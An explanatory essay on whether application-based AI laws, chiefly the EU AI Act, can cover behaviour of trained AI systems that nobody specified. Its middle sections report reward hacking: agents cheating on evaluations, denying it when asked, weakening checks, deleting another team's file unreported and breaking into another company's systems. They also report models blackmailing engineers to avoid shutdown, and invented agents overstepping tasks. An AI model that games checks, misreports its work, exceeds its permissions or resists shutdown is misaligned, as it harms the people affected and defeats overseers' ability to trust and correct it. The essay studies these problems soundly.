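# Can laws that regulate AI by its application protect against behaviour nobody specified?

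## What does it mean to regulate AI by its application?

Application-based regulation of artificial intelligence (AI) sets legal duties according to how people use a system, rather than how engineers built it or how capable it is. The best-known example is the European Union's AI Act, which the European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed in April 2021. The Act entered into force on 1 August 2024, with its duties starting in stages. Colorado and South Korea have passed similar laws.

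Suppose a company uses the same model in two products. One sorts holiday photographs into groups such as beaches and birthdays, and the other reads job applications and ranks the applicants. Under the AI Act, the photograph product carries almost no duties. The recruitment product is "high-risk", and once the relevant duties start to apply, its maker will have to control its risks, document how it works and design it for human oversight before selling it. The duties differ because a misfiled photograph is only a nuisance, while an applicant whom the software wrongly ranks near the bottom may never get an interview or learn why. In *Employment*, a guidance page on the Act, the European Commission includes automated tools that match and rank candidates among the high-risk uses, and warns that AI in recruitment may perpetuate historical patterns of discrimination.

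Regulating AI by its application relies on the maker's account of what a product is for. This works well for a tool that ranks job applicants, but less well for the most capable AI systems, because their developers train them on goals and examples and cannot list in advance everything the systems will do.

### The four tiers

The EU's AI Act divides AI systems into four risk tiers. The top tier consists of prohibited practices. The European Commission's *AI Act* overview lists nine, including social scoring, the rating of people by their conduct or character. The second tier is high-risk systems, such as software that scores exams, since a score can decide who gets into a school or a profession. Systems in the third tier have only transparency duties. Chatbot providers, for example, must make sure people know they are dealing with a machine. Everything else, such as spam filters, counts as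 minimal risk, and the Act leaves it largely alone. The European Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), a summary of the original proposal, places the vast majority of AI systems in this tier.

*Regulating AI Agents* (Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt, 2026) points out that most of the Act's substantive obligations apply only to systems in the high-risk tier. *Technology Neutrality as a Way to Future-Proof Regulation* (Ojanen, 2025) lists these obligations as risk management, technical documentation, data governance, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. The maker of a system outside the tier has none of these obligations, even if the system is just as complicated inside.

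### Two routes to high-risk status

The European Commission's *Article 6*, an online edition of the Act's classification rule, gives two ways for a system to become high-risk.

One way an AI system can be high-risk is through product law. Annex I of the Act lists existing EU laws on products. *High-risk AI systems*, a guide from the German regulator, the Bundesnetzagentur, counts 20 of these laws, covering products such as toys and medical devices. An AI system is high-risk if it is such a product or a safety component of one, and the product law requires a third-party assessment before sale. The Commission's example is AI in robot-assisted surgery.

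The other route to high-risk status is a list of uses. Annex III names eight areas, including education and employment, and particular uses within each, such as scoring exams and ranking job applicants. These uses are high-risk even if no product law applies, and no authority first has to show that a given system is dangerous.

Article 6 lets a provider exempt its own system from Annex III if it concludes that the system poses no significant risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task or prepares material for someone else's assessment. A tool that only converts CVs into a common format might qualify. The provider must document this judgement before sale, register the system, and give the documentation to an authority on request. The exception never covers systems that profile people, which makes it hard to invoke for software that ranks applicants on their personal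 qualities.

Both routes depend on the "intended purpose", the use the provider states in its instructions, sales material and technical documents. In *General principles for classification of high-risk AI systems*, the European Commission tells companies to settle that purpose before they consider the tier.

The Act gives duties to several kinds of company, and the most important are providers and deployers. The European Commission's *Article 3* gives the exact definitions. A provider develops an AI system, or has someone develop it, and supplies it under its own name or trademark, whether or not it charges for it. A deployer uses a system under its own authority in the course of its work. If a software firm sells a recruitment tool and a supermarket chain uses it to hire cashiers, the firm is the provider and the chain is the deployer. A company that builds a tool for its own use is both.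 Someone who uses AI privately at home is neither. Most of the duties for high-risk systems fall on the provider, because the maker of a product is assumed to know it best.

### A design from product safety law

All of these procedures existed before 2021. Ojanen describes the Act as fundamentally product legislation, with some protections for fundamental rights added, and traces it to the EU's "new legislative framework", the common template for laws on goods such as toys. Under this template, lawmakers write general requirements into the law, and private standards bodies turn them into technical detail. The manufacturer then demonstrates, alone or with an outside body, that the product meets the requirements (a "conformity assessment") and fixes the CE mark to it. It must do both before placing the product on the market, which in EU law means supplying it there for the first time. Public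 authorities monitor the market afterwards and can order a product off it.

The AI Act assesses systems against their intended purpose throughout, and defines a system's performance as its ability to achieve that purpose. This is sensible for ordinary goods. A toy maker knows what the toy is for, tests it for that use and for the misuse expected of a child, and then sells thousands of copies that behave like the one tested. The provider of an AI system must likewise consider "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which the Act defines as use outside the intended purpose that may result from foreseeable human behaviour or from interaction with other systems.

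Legal scholars question how widely the template can be applied. Almada and Petit (2025), in *The EU AI Act*, call the law a hybrid of product safety and fundamental rights protection, and argue that the combination can fail if it ignores the structural differences between the two traditions. The two may be hard to combine because an engineer can measure whether a surgical arm stops in time, but whether a hiring tool treats people fairly is partly a matter of judgement. Gardhouse and colleagues read the Act as resting on a tacit assumption that one can draw a boundary around a system when it goes into use and that its risks stay fairly stable afterwards. They find this assumption arguably workable for conventional AI but brittle for AI agents, which pursue a goal over many steps with limited human supervision.

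### Why lawmakers chose it

The European Commission's *Executive Summary of the Impact Assessment Report* (2021) compares five options for regulating AI, ranging from a voluntary label, through separate rules for each sector, to mandatory requirements for every AI application. Partly because of cost, the Commission preferred mandatory requirements for high-risk applications and voluntary codes of conduct for the rest. It estimated that 5–15% of AI applications would be high-risk. Compliance would add up to 4–5% to investment in those applications, and verification perhaps another 2–5%. Businesses outside the high-risk group would have to spend nothing. Industry and public authorities agreed with limiting the requirements this way, while citizens and civil society groups were more likely to disagree.

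The other reason was technology neutrality, the principle that a law should address what technologies do and avoid favouring or penalising any one of them. Ojanen traces the principle to EU telecommunications law and explains that it is appealing because rules that name no particular technique should need less rewriting when techniques change. A statute about neural networks could look dated in ten years, but employers will still be hiring people.

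Lawmakers knew that AI could behave in unexpected ways. The European Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum to COM(2021)206* (2021) reports that in October 2020 the presidency of the Council of the EU, where the member states' governments sit, called for action on the opacity, bias, "partially autonomous behaviour" and a degree of unpredictability of certain AI systems. The Commission still proposed a law that regulated AI by its use. Under the proposal, unpredictability was one more hazard for providers of high-risk systems to manage, and most systems would not be high-risk.

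Then ChatGPT appeared in late 2022. A chatbot that can draft a contract or write a computer program has no single use that determines its tier, and Ojanen finds that the original proposal was written without considering such models. During the negotiations, the European Parliament and the Council added a separate chapter on general-purpose AI models, which can do many different tasks and which other companies can build into many systems. France, Germany and Italy at first opposed the two-tier version of these rules. In a joint paper in 2023, they insisted that the Act regulates the application of AI "and not the technology as such". The final chapter nevertheless places extra duties on the most capable models.

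The Act therefore regulates systems by their use and models by their capability. Ojanen, who was looking for the benefits of neutrality, concludes that this departure from it made the Act more durable, because a law limited to specific uses would already have been badly out of date.

### What applies in December 2026

The Act's duties start on different dates, and in 2026 lawmakers changed the most important dates. The table follows the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament's research service updated in October 2026.

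| Date | What starts to apply |
|---|---|
| 2 February 2025 | Bans on the first eight prohibited practices |
| 2 August 2025 | Rules for general-purpose models, without fines on their providers |
| 2 August 2026 | Most remaining rules, including transparency duties; enforcement of the rules already in application |
| 2 December 2026 | Bans on AI systems that generate non-consensual intimate images or child sexual abuse material |
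| 2 December 2027 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex III (listed uses) |
| 2 August 2028 | Duties for high-risk systems under Annex I (regulated products) |

The duties for Annex III systems were originally due to apply on 2 August 2026. The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), an amendment known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them by sixteen months and the duties for systems in regulated products by a year. The amendment appeared in the EU's Official Journal on 24 July 2026.

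The reasons given in the recitals are late technical standards and the slow creation of national authorities. According to the Parliament's research service, the Commission asked the European standards bodies in May 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025. The bodies missed that deadline and a second one in August 2025. By October 2026 they had published only one harmonised standard, on quality management, and were still working on the rest. Without standards, providers have broad requirements but no agreed way to show that they meet them.

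Some high-risk systems will be exempt from the new requirements even after the new dates. If a provider has lawfully sold at least one unit of a system before the relevant date, it may keep selling the same type and model without meeting the requirements, unless the design changes significantly.

The amendment also narrowed the product route. A component now has a "safety function" only if the provider intends it to prevent or reduce dangers to health and safety. AI meant only for convenience or better performance has no such function. But the definition of a safety component still has a second part, which covers any component whose failure or malfunction endangers people or property, whatever the provider intended it for.

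The newest bans go slightly beyond a system's declared purpose. They cover systems that providers intend to make the forbidden images, as well as systems with some other purpose if the images are a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome" and the provider lacks reasonable and adequate safeguards against them. The bans can therefore cover general image software even if its maker never advertises the forbidden use, but only if someone could have foreseen that use.

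As of December 2026, the bans and the rules for general-purpose models are in force, but the high-risk requirements, which are central to the application-based approach, do not yet apply. No provider has yet had to make a recruitment tool or an exam scorer comply with them, and the authorities have not yet enforced them.

### Colorado and South Korea

Colorado's experience is more discouraging. EPIC's *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law* (2026) recounts that the state passed a law in 2024 on AI in important decisions about people's access to jobs, health care, education and housing. Developers and deployers of "high-risk" systems would have owed a duty of reasonable care, but the law never took effect. After delays and a lawsuit by the AI company xAI, the state repealed and replaced it on 14 May 2026. According to ArentFox Schiff's *Colorado Replaces Its Landmark AI Act With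 New Framework*, the new law drops the duty of care and the annual impact assessments but keeps duties of disclosure and record-keeping. It still applies by use, to automated tools that materially influence "consequential decisions" about consumers. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) cautioned in May that xAI's challenge could delay it.

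South Korea's AI Basic Act took effect on 22 January 2026. Eichen, in *A window into South Korea's AI Basic Act*, groups it with the EU and Colorado laws and notes that it has separate safety requirements for frontier models, the most advanced ones. The part of the act that regulates AI by its use covers "high-impact" AI in fields such as health care and nuclear safety. The government has given companies a grace period of at least a year. According to the US International Trade Administration, officials will generally hold off on investigations and fines during that period unless a case involves serious harm such as loss of life.

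## Why can developers not say in advance what a trained system will do?

A programmer who writes recruitment software by hand might include a rule that rejects applicants without a driving licence. Anyone who can read the code can find the rule, predict how it will affect the next applicant, and delete it if it is unfair. Large programs have many bugs, but programmers can still read the instructions.

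A trained model contains no such list of instructions. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes deep learning, the method behind today's general-purpose models. The model is a network of simple units joined by connections of different strengths, or "weights". Developers run examples through the network, and when it makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the weights so that it does better. After enough adjustments, the model can translate a contract or write a program. The developer can look up any weight, but the weights are only numbers and can't be read the way a rule about driving licences can.

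A model's behaviour in a new situation depends on how it generalises from its training. "Unspecified behaviour" is behaviour that results from this generalisation and that no one wrote into the system. Much of it is welcome, because a model that could only repeat its training examples would be of little use. But generalisation also produces behaviour that nobody wants.

### What developers specify at each stage

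In pre-training, the first stage of building a general-purpose model, developers give the model billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months. With text, the task is to predict what comes next. Developers choose the examples and the task, but not the patterns the model learns. The examples may include both medical textbooks and science fiction about murderous computers, and the model scores well for predicting either accurately. Nothing at this stage determines which of them it will resemble when someone asks it for help.

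Developers then train the model on examples of good answers, which is called supervised fine-tuning. They specify the answers, but the same answers can fit several principles. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained one copy of a small language model on documents that explained certain cheese preferences as a liking for affordable things, and another copy on documents that explained the same preferences as a liking for American things. They then fine-tuned both copies on identical conversations that expressed preferences such as cream cheese over Brie. Afterwards the first copy favoured cheaper options in art and transport, while the second took more pro-American positions on economic and cultural questions. The conversations fitted both principles, so they could not determine which one a model would learn.

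The last main stage is reinforcement learning, in which developers reward outputs they want and penalise others. The reward may come from people's ratings or from an automatic check, such as whether a program passes its tests. Developers specify what counts as success, but not how the model should achieve it.

Even a harmless-looking reward can have odd results. Rogero (2026), in *The State of Reward Hacking in AI*, recounts how several versions of OpenAI's ChatGPT started talking about goblins and gremlins. OpenAI had built an automatic scorer to give its models a "Nerdy" personality, and the scorer happened to give higher scores to answers that mentioned mischievous creatures. The models learned to mention them, and OpenAI then used some of those answers to train new models, which strengthened the habit. The company explained this in April 2026, after the goblins had appeared.

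After training, developers often connect the model to tools such as a web browser and memory, which turns it into an AI agent. The agent can meet situations that none of the training stages covered.

### Reward hacking

The goblins are a mild case of reward hacking, a common problem in which a system scores well on the measured objective in a way its designers did not want. Reward hacking is possible because the measure is usually a stand-in for something harder to measure. For example, a developer wants working code but rewards code that passes the tests.

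*A Review of the Evidence for Existential Risk from AI* (Hadshar, 2023) describes a classic example, in which OpenAI trained an agent to play the boat-racing video game CoastRunners and rewarded it for hitting targets along the course. The agent learned to earn the most points by going in a circle, repeatedly crashing and catching fire, instead of heading for the finish line.

Hadshar also describes a healthcare screening system, in use in 2019, whose makers trained it to predict what each patient's care would cost. Less money was spent on Black patients' care because of unequal access, so the system rated them as less sick than white patients, even when they had more chronic illnesses. The system did what its makers had trained it to do, but cost was a poor measure of illness.

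Today's agents have many more ways to cheat, because they can edit files, search the web and sometimes change the test itself. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) examines the most advanced models, and its *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports cheating in all of the institute's capability evaluations. *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* (Constantin, 2026) adds that AISI tested five models on cybersecurity tasks, and that most did not admit to cheating when asked.

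How often agents cheat varies widely between models. In December 2026, the security company Gray Swan launched the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of its own tests. It covers 20 models and measures cheating on ordinary tasks as the share of runs in which the agent cheated, averaged over 25 scenarios. The rates range from 0.8% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra to 62.8% for Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*). In one run, an agent told to free up space in a shared file store deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was still using, and finished without reporting it.

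These percentages are rough because Gray Swan repeated each variant only five times. Claude Opus 5.5, for example, scored 4.1%, with a confidence interval of 1.2% to 7.8%. Gray Swan also sells private evaluations to AI developers, although it says it pays for the public ones itself. Still, the gap between the best and worst models is far too wide to be noise. Some developers have evidently reduced cheating a great deal, though none of the rates Faisal reports is zero.

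A model that behaves well on easy tasks may not do so on hard ones. In *Reward Hacking Benchmark*, Thaman (2026) gave 13 models tasks with natural shortcuts, such as skipping a verification step or tampering with a function that affects the evaluation. The lowest cheating rate was 0%. But as Rogero notes, Thaman found that models that do not cheat on the standard tasks may start to cheat on harder versions.

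Telling an agent not to cheat does not reliably stop it. Rogero reproduces results that METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, published in 2025. With the original instructions, the cheating rate was 80%. Adding "Please do not cheat" left it at 80%, and when the instructions asked for only the methods that the task's designer likely intended, the rate was 95%. The models tested are now old, but METR's 2026 work still found agents that sometimes ignored such instructions even while mentioning them in their written reasoning.

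An agent's behaviour can also depend on what other agents do. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents built on six leading models. The agents worked in teams and could see a shared record of their teammates' submissions. When Vaid told them that work passing the visible tests would be accepted, 33% cheated in the first round, while the record was still empty. Among agents that saw a teammate's accepted cheat, 94% cheated. Even when an AI reviewer had rejected the cheat, 34% cheated. In networks of 256 agents, the rate was 44% for those with a cheating neighbour and 2% for the others. A provider that tests its agent alone could therefore find a much lower rate of cheating than its customers will see when they run the agent in a team.

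Most of these figures come from tests, where cheating may do little damage. But Rogero cites a study in which the research group Transluce searched real coding sessions for agents that overstated their success or weakened the checks on their work. In nearly 2% of sessions, the behaviour was flagrant or had serious consequences. In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of another company, Hugging Face, apparently to cheat on a test.

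It is unclear whether the problem grows as models improve. Rogero finds that more capable models cheat in more sophisticated ways, but that studies disagree on whether they cheat more often.

### Goal misgeneralisation

Better measures would reduce reward hacking, but a system can also go wrong when the developer has measured exactly the right thing. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) showed this with CoinRun, a simple video game. The player starts on the left of each level and must get past enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. The researchers rewarded their agent only for reaching the coin.

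During training, the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers later put it in random places, the agent still avoided the obstacles and ran to the right-hand end, but it generally ignored the coin.

Langosco and colleagues call the reward they trained on, R, the intended objective. The agent behaved as if it had a different objective, R′, which was to reach the end of the level. In training, the two always went together, so an agent following R′ earned just as much as one following R. The difference showed only when the coin moved. They define goal misgeneralisation as what happens when an agent stays competent in a new environment but earns little reward because it appears to pursue R′ instead of R.

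An agent that had lost its skills would fall into a pit at the start of the level. Langosco and colleagues argue that an agent that competently pursues the wrong goal might be more dangerous, because it can use its skills to bring about arbitrarily bad outcomes, while an incompetent agent can only cause accidents.

The right generalisation is not always obvious. In another of their experiments, the researchers trained an agent to find a yellow diagonal line in a maze. They then offered it a choice between a red line and a yellow gem, where a person might have chosen either. The agent chose the gem 89% of the time. It had learned to follow colour more than shape, although nothing in its training had made one more important than the other.

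More varied training helps a lot. When Langosco and colleagues placed the coin at random in just 2% of the training levels, the agent became much better at going for it. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) reports that, in a repeat of the experiment, an agent trained with coins spread over the last fifth of the level could find them anywhere. Varied training was less effective in a maze with a piece of cheese, where the agent kept heading for the cheese's usual corner until the researchers varied the cheese's position over quite a large area.

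To use this remedy, a developer has to know what to vary. Moving the coin is easy once someone has noticed that it is always on the right. But a general-purpose model learns from an enormous amount of material, and nobody can check all the accidental correlations in it.

These experiments were small and harmed nobody. Hadshar reviewed the research in 2023 and found strong evidence of reward hacking but only sparse examples of goal misgeneralisation, which were open to interpretation and not harmful in themselves. The games show that the problem can occur, but a regulator cannot use them to estimate how often it occurs in commercial products.

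### Underspecification

If you know only that two numbers add up to ten, you can't tell whether they are 5 and 5, 1 and 9, or some other pair. D'Amour, Heller and colleagues (2020) argue in *Underspecification Presents Challenges for Credibility in Modern Machine Learning* that ordinary machine learning has the same problem.

Developers usually test a model on data that comes from the same source as the training data but was not used in training. The training process could produce different models that score about equally well on this test. If those models behave differently outside the test, the process is underspecified. The developer will get one of them and cannot tell from the test which one.

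The paper's experiments tested this on systems for recognising images, reading medical scans, processing language and making predictions from health records. The researchers trained several copies of each model with the same design and data, changing only arbitrary details such as the random seed, a number that sets the random choices made during training. All the copies did equally well on the standard test. But in every application they studied, the copies' results diverged on stress tests, which for example used altered images or scored different groups of people separately.

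Misleading training data is a familiar but incomplete explanation for such failures. D'Amour and colleagues mention a system for diagnosing skin cancer that relied heavily on the ink marks doctors had drawn around suspicious spots. If bad data were the only cause, every copy trained on it should have the same fault. But the copies in the experiments had different faults, so a developer could not predict them from the data and the design alone.

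The study is from 2020 and its models were much narrower than today's, but its finding still poses a problem for product law. Unlike a toy maker, a developer that repeats the same training process may get a product that has the same test score but behaves differently. The study recommends testing for the particular behaviour that matters, which can reveal the difference, but only if someone thinks of the test.

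### How far can developers shape behaviour?

Developers can do something about behaviour they did not specify. The best evidence comes from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models. In 2025 its researchers placed models from several companies in fictional dilemmas, and some of the models blackmailed engineers to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to train this behaviour out of Claude.

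The researchers concluded that the main cause was a gap in the training. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training had consisted of conversations with a user, in which the model had no tools. This had worked well enough for a chatbot, but it did not cover an agent with access to a company's email. The researchers believe that the model then fell back on what it had absorbed in pre-training, including science fiction in which AI systems behave badly. Using the model as an agent had exposed behaviour that nobody had seen in the chatbot.

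Kutasov and colleagues tested Claude Sonnet 4 for blackmail, sabotage and framing someone for a crime. They first generated thousands of dilemmas similar to those in the tests and trained the model on about 10,000 responses in which it behaved well, but its average rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the responses also discussed the ethical reasons for behaving well, the rate fell to about 3%, and with almost three times as much data it fell to about 1%.

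The researchers also trained the model in a less direct way, on conversations in which a user faced an ethical dilemma and the model gave thoughtful advice. In these conversations the model had no decision of its own to make and no tools to use. This training matched the 1% result with about one twenty-eighth of the data, and the model did better on a broader set of automated checks.

The broader checks matter because a developer can improve a test score without improving much else. Training on dilemmas that resembled the test reduced misconduct on the test, but not on separate audits. Kutasov and colleagues call such training risky because it makes bad behaviour harder to detect while leaving much of it in place. A regulator that relied on a fixed, published test could encourage developers to train this way.

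Other methods also carried over to new situations. Anthropic writes a document, called a "constitution", that describes how its model Claude should act and why. Training on documents about the constitution and stories about AI systems that behave well cut the blackmail rate in one experiment from 65% to 19%. Li and colleagues used a similar method on two models from another company and reduced misconduct from 68% to 5% in one and from 54% to 7% in the other.

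These large improvements are evidence against the claim that trained systems are simply unpredictable. A developer that explains the reasons for good behaviour and varies the training can make harmful behaviour much rarer, even in situations it did not train for. But this does not let the developer say in advance what the model will do. Kutasov and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot list every scenario in which Claude might misbehave, and cannot rule out harmful actions that their tests would miss. They also do not expect these methods to stop a model from learning to reward hack if its training encourages it.

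Testing before release can reduce the uncertainty, within statistical limits, but Bengio and colleagues report that reliable testing has become harder. Models now more often distinguish a test from real use and exploit loopholes in the test.

### Unforeseen uses and unforeseen behaviour

A provider may not foresee what people will use its system for, or how the system will behave when they use it. These failures are easy to confuse because both can lead to harm the provider never considered. The table gives an invented example of each combination.

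| | The provider foresaw the behaviour | The provider did not foresee the behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| The provider foresaw the use | A recruitment tool ranks women lower because the company hired few women in the past. | A coding agent frees up storage, as its owner asked, by deleting files that another team needs. |
| The provider did not foresee the use | A school marks exams with a general writing assistant, which makes the kind of factual mistakes its provider warned about. | A clinic asks an office agent to shorten its waiting list, and the agent removes patients from it. |

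Nobody programs a recruitment tool to discriminate against women, so its bias is unspecified behaviour. Developers can still foresee it, because they know that such tools can learn bias from past decisions, and they can test for it. The provider of the system used to mark exams knows its weaknesses but does not know that a pupil's grade will depend on them.

The coding agent is a harder case for a law based on intended purpose, because its provider described the use correctly and the customer used it as described. The clinic's agent combines both problems, since its provider had no reason to think about patients, and neither the provider nor the clinic expected it to shorten the list in that way.

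Whether someone foresaw a behaviour also depends on how precisely one describes it. After the tests of 2026, any provider of a coding agent should expect it to cheat sometimes. Far fewer could have predicted that it would delete a particular team's files on a particular day. A provider can prepare for the general danger without predicting the exact act, for instance by limiting which files the agent can delete.

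None of the four examples involves deliberate misuse. The school and the clinic used their systems in ways the provider had not planned, but they had ordinary aims and would have been dismayed by the results. A fraudster who uses a chatbot to write scam emails, by contrast, intends the harm, and the chatbot does what the fraudster asks. Bengio and colleagues also treat malicious use and malfunctions as separate categories of risk.

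## Which risk tier does a general-purpose system belong to?

Under the AI Act, a provider determines the risk tier of its own system before the first sale, based on its own description of the system's "intended purpose". Article 3(12) defines this as the use the provider intends, including the setting and conditions of use, as described in its instructions, advertising and technical documents.

For the uses listed in Annex III, classification depends almost entirely on this definition. According to the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026), a system cannot be high-risk under Annex III unless its intended purpose includes one of those uses. If it does, the system is high-risk even before it is first used.

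Software that ranks job applicants is high-risk even if a recruiter reads every ranking and makes every decision. Human involvement matters only for the exemption in Article 6(3), which covers systems that perform narrow procedural tasks, do preparatory work, improve the result of finished human work, or look for patterns in past decisions. A provider whose system meets one of these four conditions does not have to show separately that it is harmless, although the Commission wants the conditions read narrowly. Software that sorts documents into "useful" and "less useful" probably does not qualify, because sorting them this way already involves a judgement about them. All four conditions concern the task a system is intended to perform, so the exemption also depends on the provider's stated purpose.

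### Systems sold for everything

This is manageable for an exam scorer but much harder for an assistant that its maker advertises for any kind of office work. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI Systems in the AI Act*, objected that the law relied on intended purposes even as more and more systems had none. Their example was GPT-3, a language model that OpenAI released in June 2020, ten months before the Commission proposed the Act. The Commission had set out its approach in a white paper in February 2020 and did not change it. Boine and Rolnick called this path dependence, meaning that earlier decisions constrained later ones. They compared the rules that lawmakers added after ChatGPT to a square peg in a round hole.

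Boine and Rolnick trace the problem to the scandals of the late 2010s. In one, the news organisation ProPublica found bias against Black defendants in COMPAS, a program that US courts used to estimate how likely defendants were to reoffend. COMPAS was mainly a statistical regression on a handful of variables, such as age and number of prior arrests. Boine and Rolnick argue that regulating by intended purpose suited software like this, which does one job. They also show that the Commission's definition of AI narrowed. In 2018 it defined AI as systems that act with some autonomy to achieve goals, but its 2021 proposal described software that generates outputs for "human-defined objectives".

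The final Act defines AI systems more broadly, to include those with "varying levels of autonomy" and "explicit or implicit objectives". Lawmakers thus accepted that a system may have objectives nobody has stated, but the Act still sorts systems by the purpose the provider states.

Boine and Rolnick were writing about drafts, and they overstate the difficulty in one respect. A company that advertises an assistant for every task has stated a purpose, though a very broad one. Regulators still have to decide which risk tier that purpose belongs to.

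### The Commission's draft answer

The European Commission answered this question on 19 May 2026, more than three months after its deadline. If a provider presents a system as broadly applicable and does not consistently limit its use or exclude high-risk uses, the Commission will treat those uses as part of the system's purpose, which makes the system high-risk. This applies especially where the system is capable of such uses and the provider could reasonably foresee them.

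A provider cannot avoid this just by adding a sentence to its terms of service. Limits on use have to be clear, concrete and consistent in all the provider's materials. If the advertisements show an assistant picking candidates for interview, the provider cannot rely on terms that forbid that use.

This reverses what some companies had assumed. The title of a post by Smith (2026), *A general intended purpose includes all high risk use cases by default*, is a fair summary of the passage. The law firm DLA Piper, in *EU Commission draft guidelines on classification of "high-risk" AI systems* (2026), describes the passage as in effect a presumption against broadly marketed systems, and says this presumption may be hard to rebut. Many providers openly promote their assistants for recruitment, legal research and public-sector decisions.

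The Commission also wants to judge linked systems together. Suppose one agent extracts work histories from CVs, another compares them with a job description, and a third invites the five closest matches to interview. The first might look like a clerical tool, but together the agents select people for jobs, so the draft treats them as a single high-risk system. The law firm Freshfields notes that only genuinely separable components with procedural or preparatory functions can stay outside that system.

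The draft is not entirely clear about agents. In one passage, the Commission applies this rule to linked agents only if their actions together serve an intended high-risk purpose. In another, it seems to deny the Article 6(3) exemption to any part of an interconnected agentic system, without repeating that condition. If the condition always applies, the rule would still not cover agents that produce a ranking nobody configured them to produce.

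Judging systems together also does not settle who is responsible for them. In *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act*, Schnurr (2026) imagines a hospital where one vendor's software scores patients' risk before surgery and another's uses the score to set alarms on the ward. The first vendor updates its software within the limits it declared in advance. The alarms may then work less well, although nobody has changed the alarm software and neither system has changed enough on its own to need a new assessment.

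The guidelines will not be binding even when final, because only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret the Act authoritatively. The consultation closed on 23 July 2026, and the compliance company Secure Privacy reports that the Commission promised a final version by the end of the year. None appears to have been published by early December, so we don't yet know whether the final version will keep the passage on general-purpose systems.

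### Does the customer decide the purpose?

Commentary from the law firm DLA Piper starts from a different position, that the user of a general-purpose assistant defines its intended purpose by choosing the specific use. A bank that uses ChatGPT to assess borrowers would then be responsible for that use, and OpenAI would not. This has some appeal, because the bank knows how it is using the software and OpenAI may not.

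This is hard to reconcile with Article 3(12), which names the provider. But the Act reaches a similar result through Article 25. Under the text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, anyone who changes the intended purpose of a system that "has not been classified as high-risk", so that it becomes high-risk, takes on the duties of its provider. The rule expressly includes general-purpose systems.

Schnurr gives the example of a company that licenses a chat system and builds a tool on it to filter job applicants. The company becomes the provider of a high-risk system even if it hasn't altered the chat system, because the new purpose is what counts.

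The two readings differ most when a maker has not excluded high-risk uses. On the Commission's view, the assistant was high-risk from its first sale, so its maker has the provider's duties and a customer who uses it for hiring is only a deployer. On the other reading, the user defines the purpose, so those duties fall on the customer. Even on the Commission's view, if the maker should have classified the assistant as high-risk but did not, someone could argue that it "has not been classified" and that Article 25 therefore moves the duties to the customer.

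### An office agent that ranks applicants

An invented example shows how the duties move. In 2028, after the Annex III rules have started to apply, a software company launches an agent that answers email, fills in spreadsheets and arranges meetings. Its terms forbid using the agent for hiring decisions. A hotel group buys the agent.

| What happens | Is the agent high-risk? | What the maker owes | What the hotel group owes |
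|---|---|---|---|
| The maker excludes hiring in all its materials, and the hotel uses the agent for office work. | No | No high-risk duties | No high-risk duties |
| The maker excludes hiring in its terms, but its advertisements show the agent choosing candidates. | Yes, under the draft guidelines | All the provider's duties, from the first sale | A deployer's duties |
| The maker excludes hiring everywhere, and hotel staff use the agent to summarise and compare CVs. | Unclear | Nothing for this use | Possibly a provider's duties |
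| The maker excludes hiring everywhere, and the hotel tells the agent to rank applicants. | Yes | Nothing for this use, and no duty under Article 25(2) to help the hotel | A provider's duties, as well as a deployer's |
| The maker excludes hiring everywhere, and the agent ranks applicants without anyone asking it to. | Unclear | Unclear | Unclear |

The consistent exclusion in the first row leaves almost no record. The duty to register an exemption under Article 6(3), which lawmakers simplified in 2026 but kept, applies only to systems that fall under Annex III. The maker of the office agent has ruled out every Annex III use, so it has nothing to register, and the authorities get no list of agents whose makers have done the same.

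Because the misleading advertisements in the second row make the whole agent high-risk, a customer who uses it only to book meeting rooms is, on a literal reading, deploying a high-risk system.

Schnurr considers a company whose recruiters rank candidates by hand but sometimes ask a general-purpose assistant to compare the candidates' skills and degrees, and finds it unclear whether this makes the company a provider. The Commission's draft would allow a purely factual summary but not one that appreciably influences who gets an interview, and a busy recruiter may not notice the difference. Schnurr warns that a low threshold would turn many ordinary users into providers. Apple, Booking.com and Microsoft supported the series that includes the paper, and companies like these have an interest in where the threshold is set. But the concern is reasonable, because few offices could carry out a conformity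 assessment for a chatbot.

Then the hotel's personnel manager tells the agent to rank 400 applicants for a receptionist's job and interviews the top 20. The hotel has given the agent a high-risk purpose, so it replaces the agent's maker as the provider of that particular system. The exemption in Article 6(3) does not apply, because ranking people on their suitability is profiling. The hotel now has to manage the risks and document the workings of an agent it did not build.

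The hotel will get little help. The European Parliament and Council's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) lists what an original provider owes a new one, including technical documentation, information about known limitations and failure modes, and access for testing. But none of this applies if the original provider has "clearly specified" that customers may not turn its system into a high-risk one, as the maker of the office agent did. Another paragraph of Article 25 requires the provider of a high-risk system and its suppliers to agree in writing on the information and access the provider needs. The hotel might try to invoke that paragraph, but a maker that has forbidden the use has little reason to sign.

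This result is defensible. The hotel broke the terms, and it could have bought a recruitment tool whose provider would have done the compliance work. The rule may also deter other hotels from doing the same, but only if they know about it, and a manager who types one sentence into an office assistant is unlikely to realise that the company has just become the provider of a high-risk AI system.

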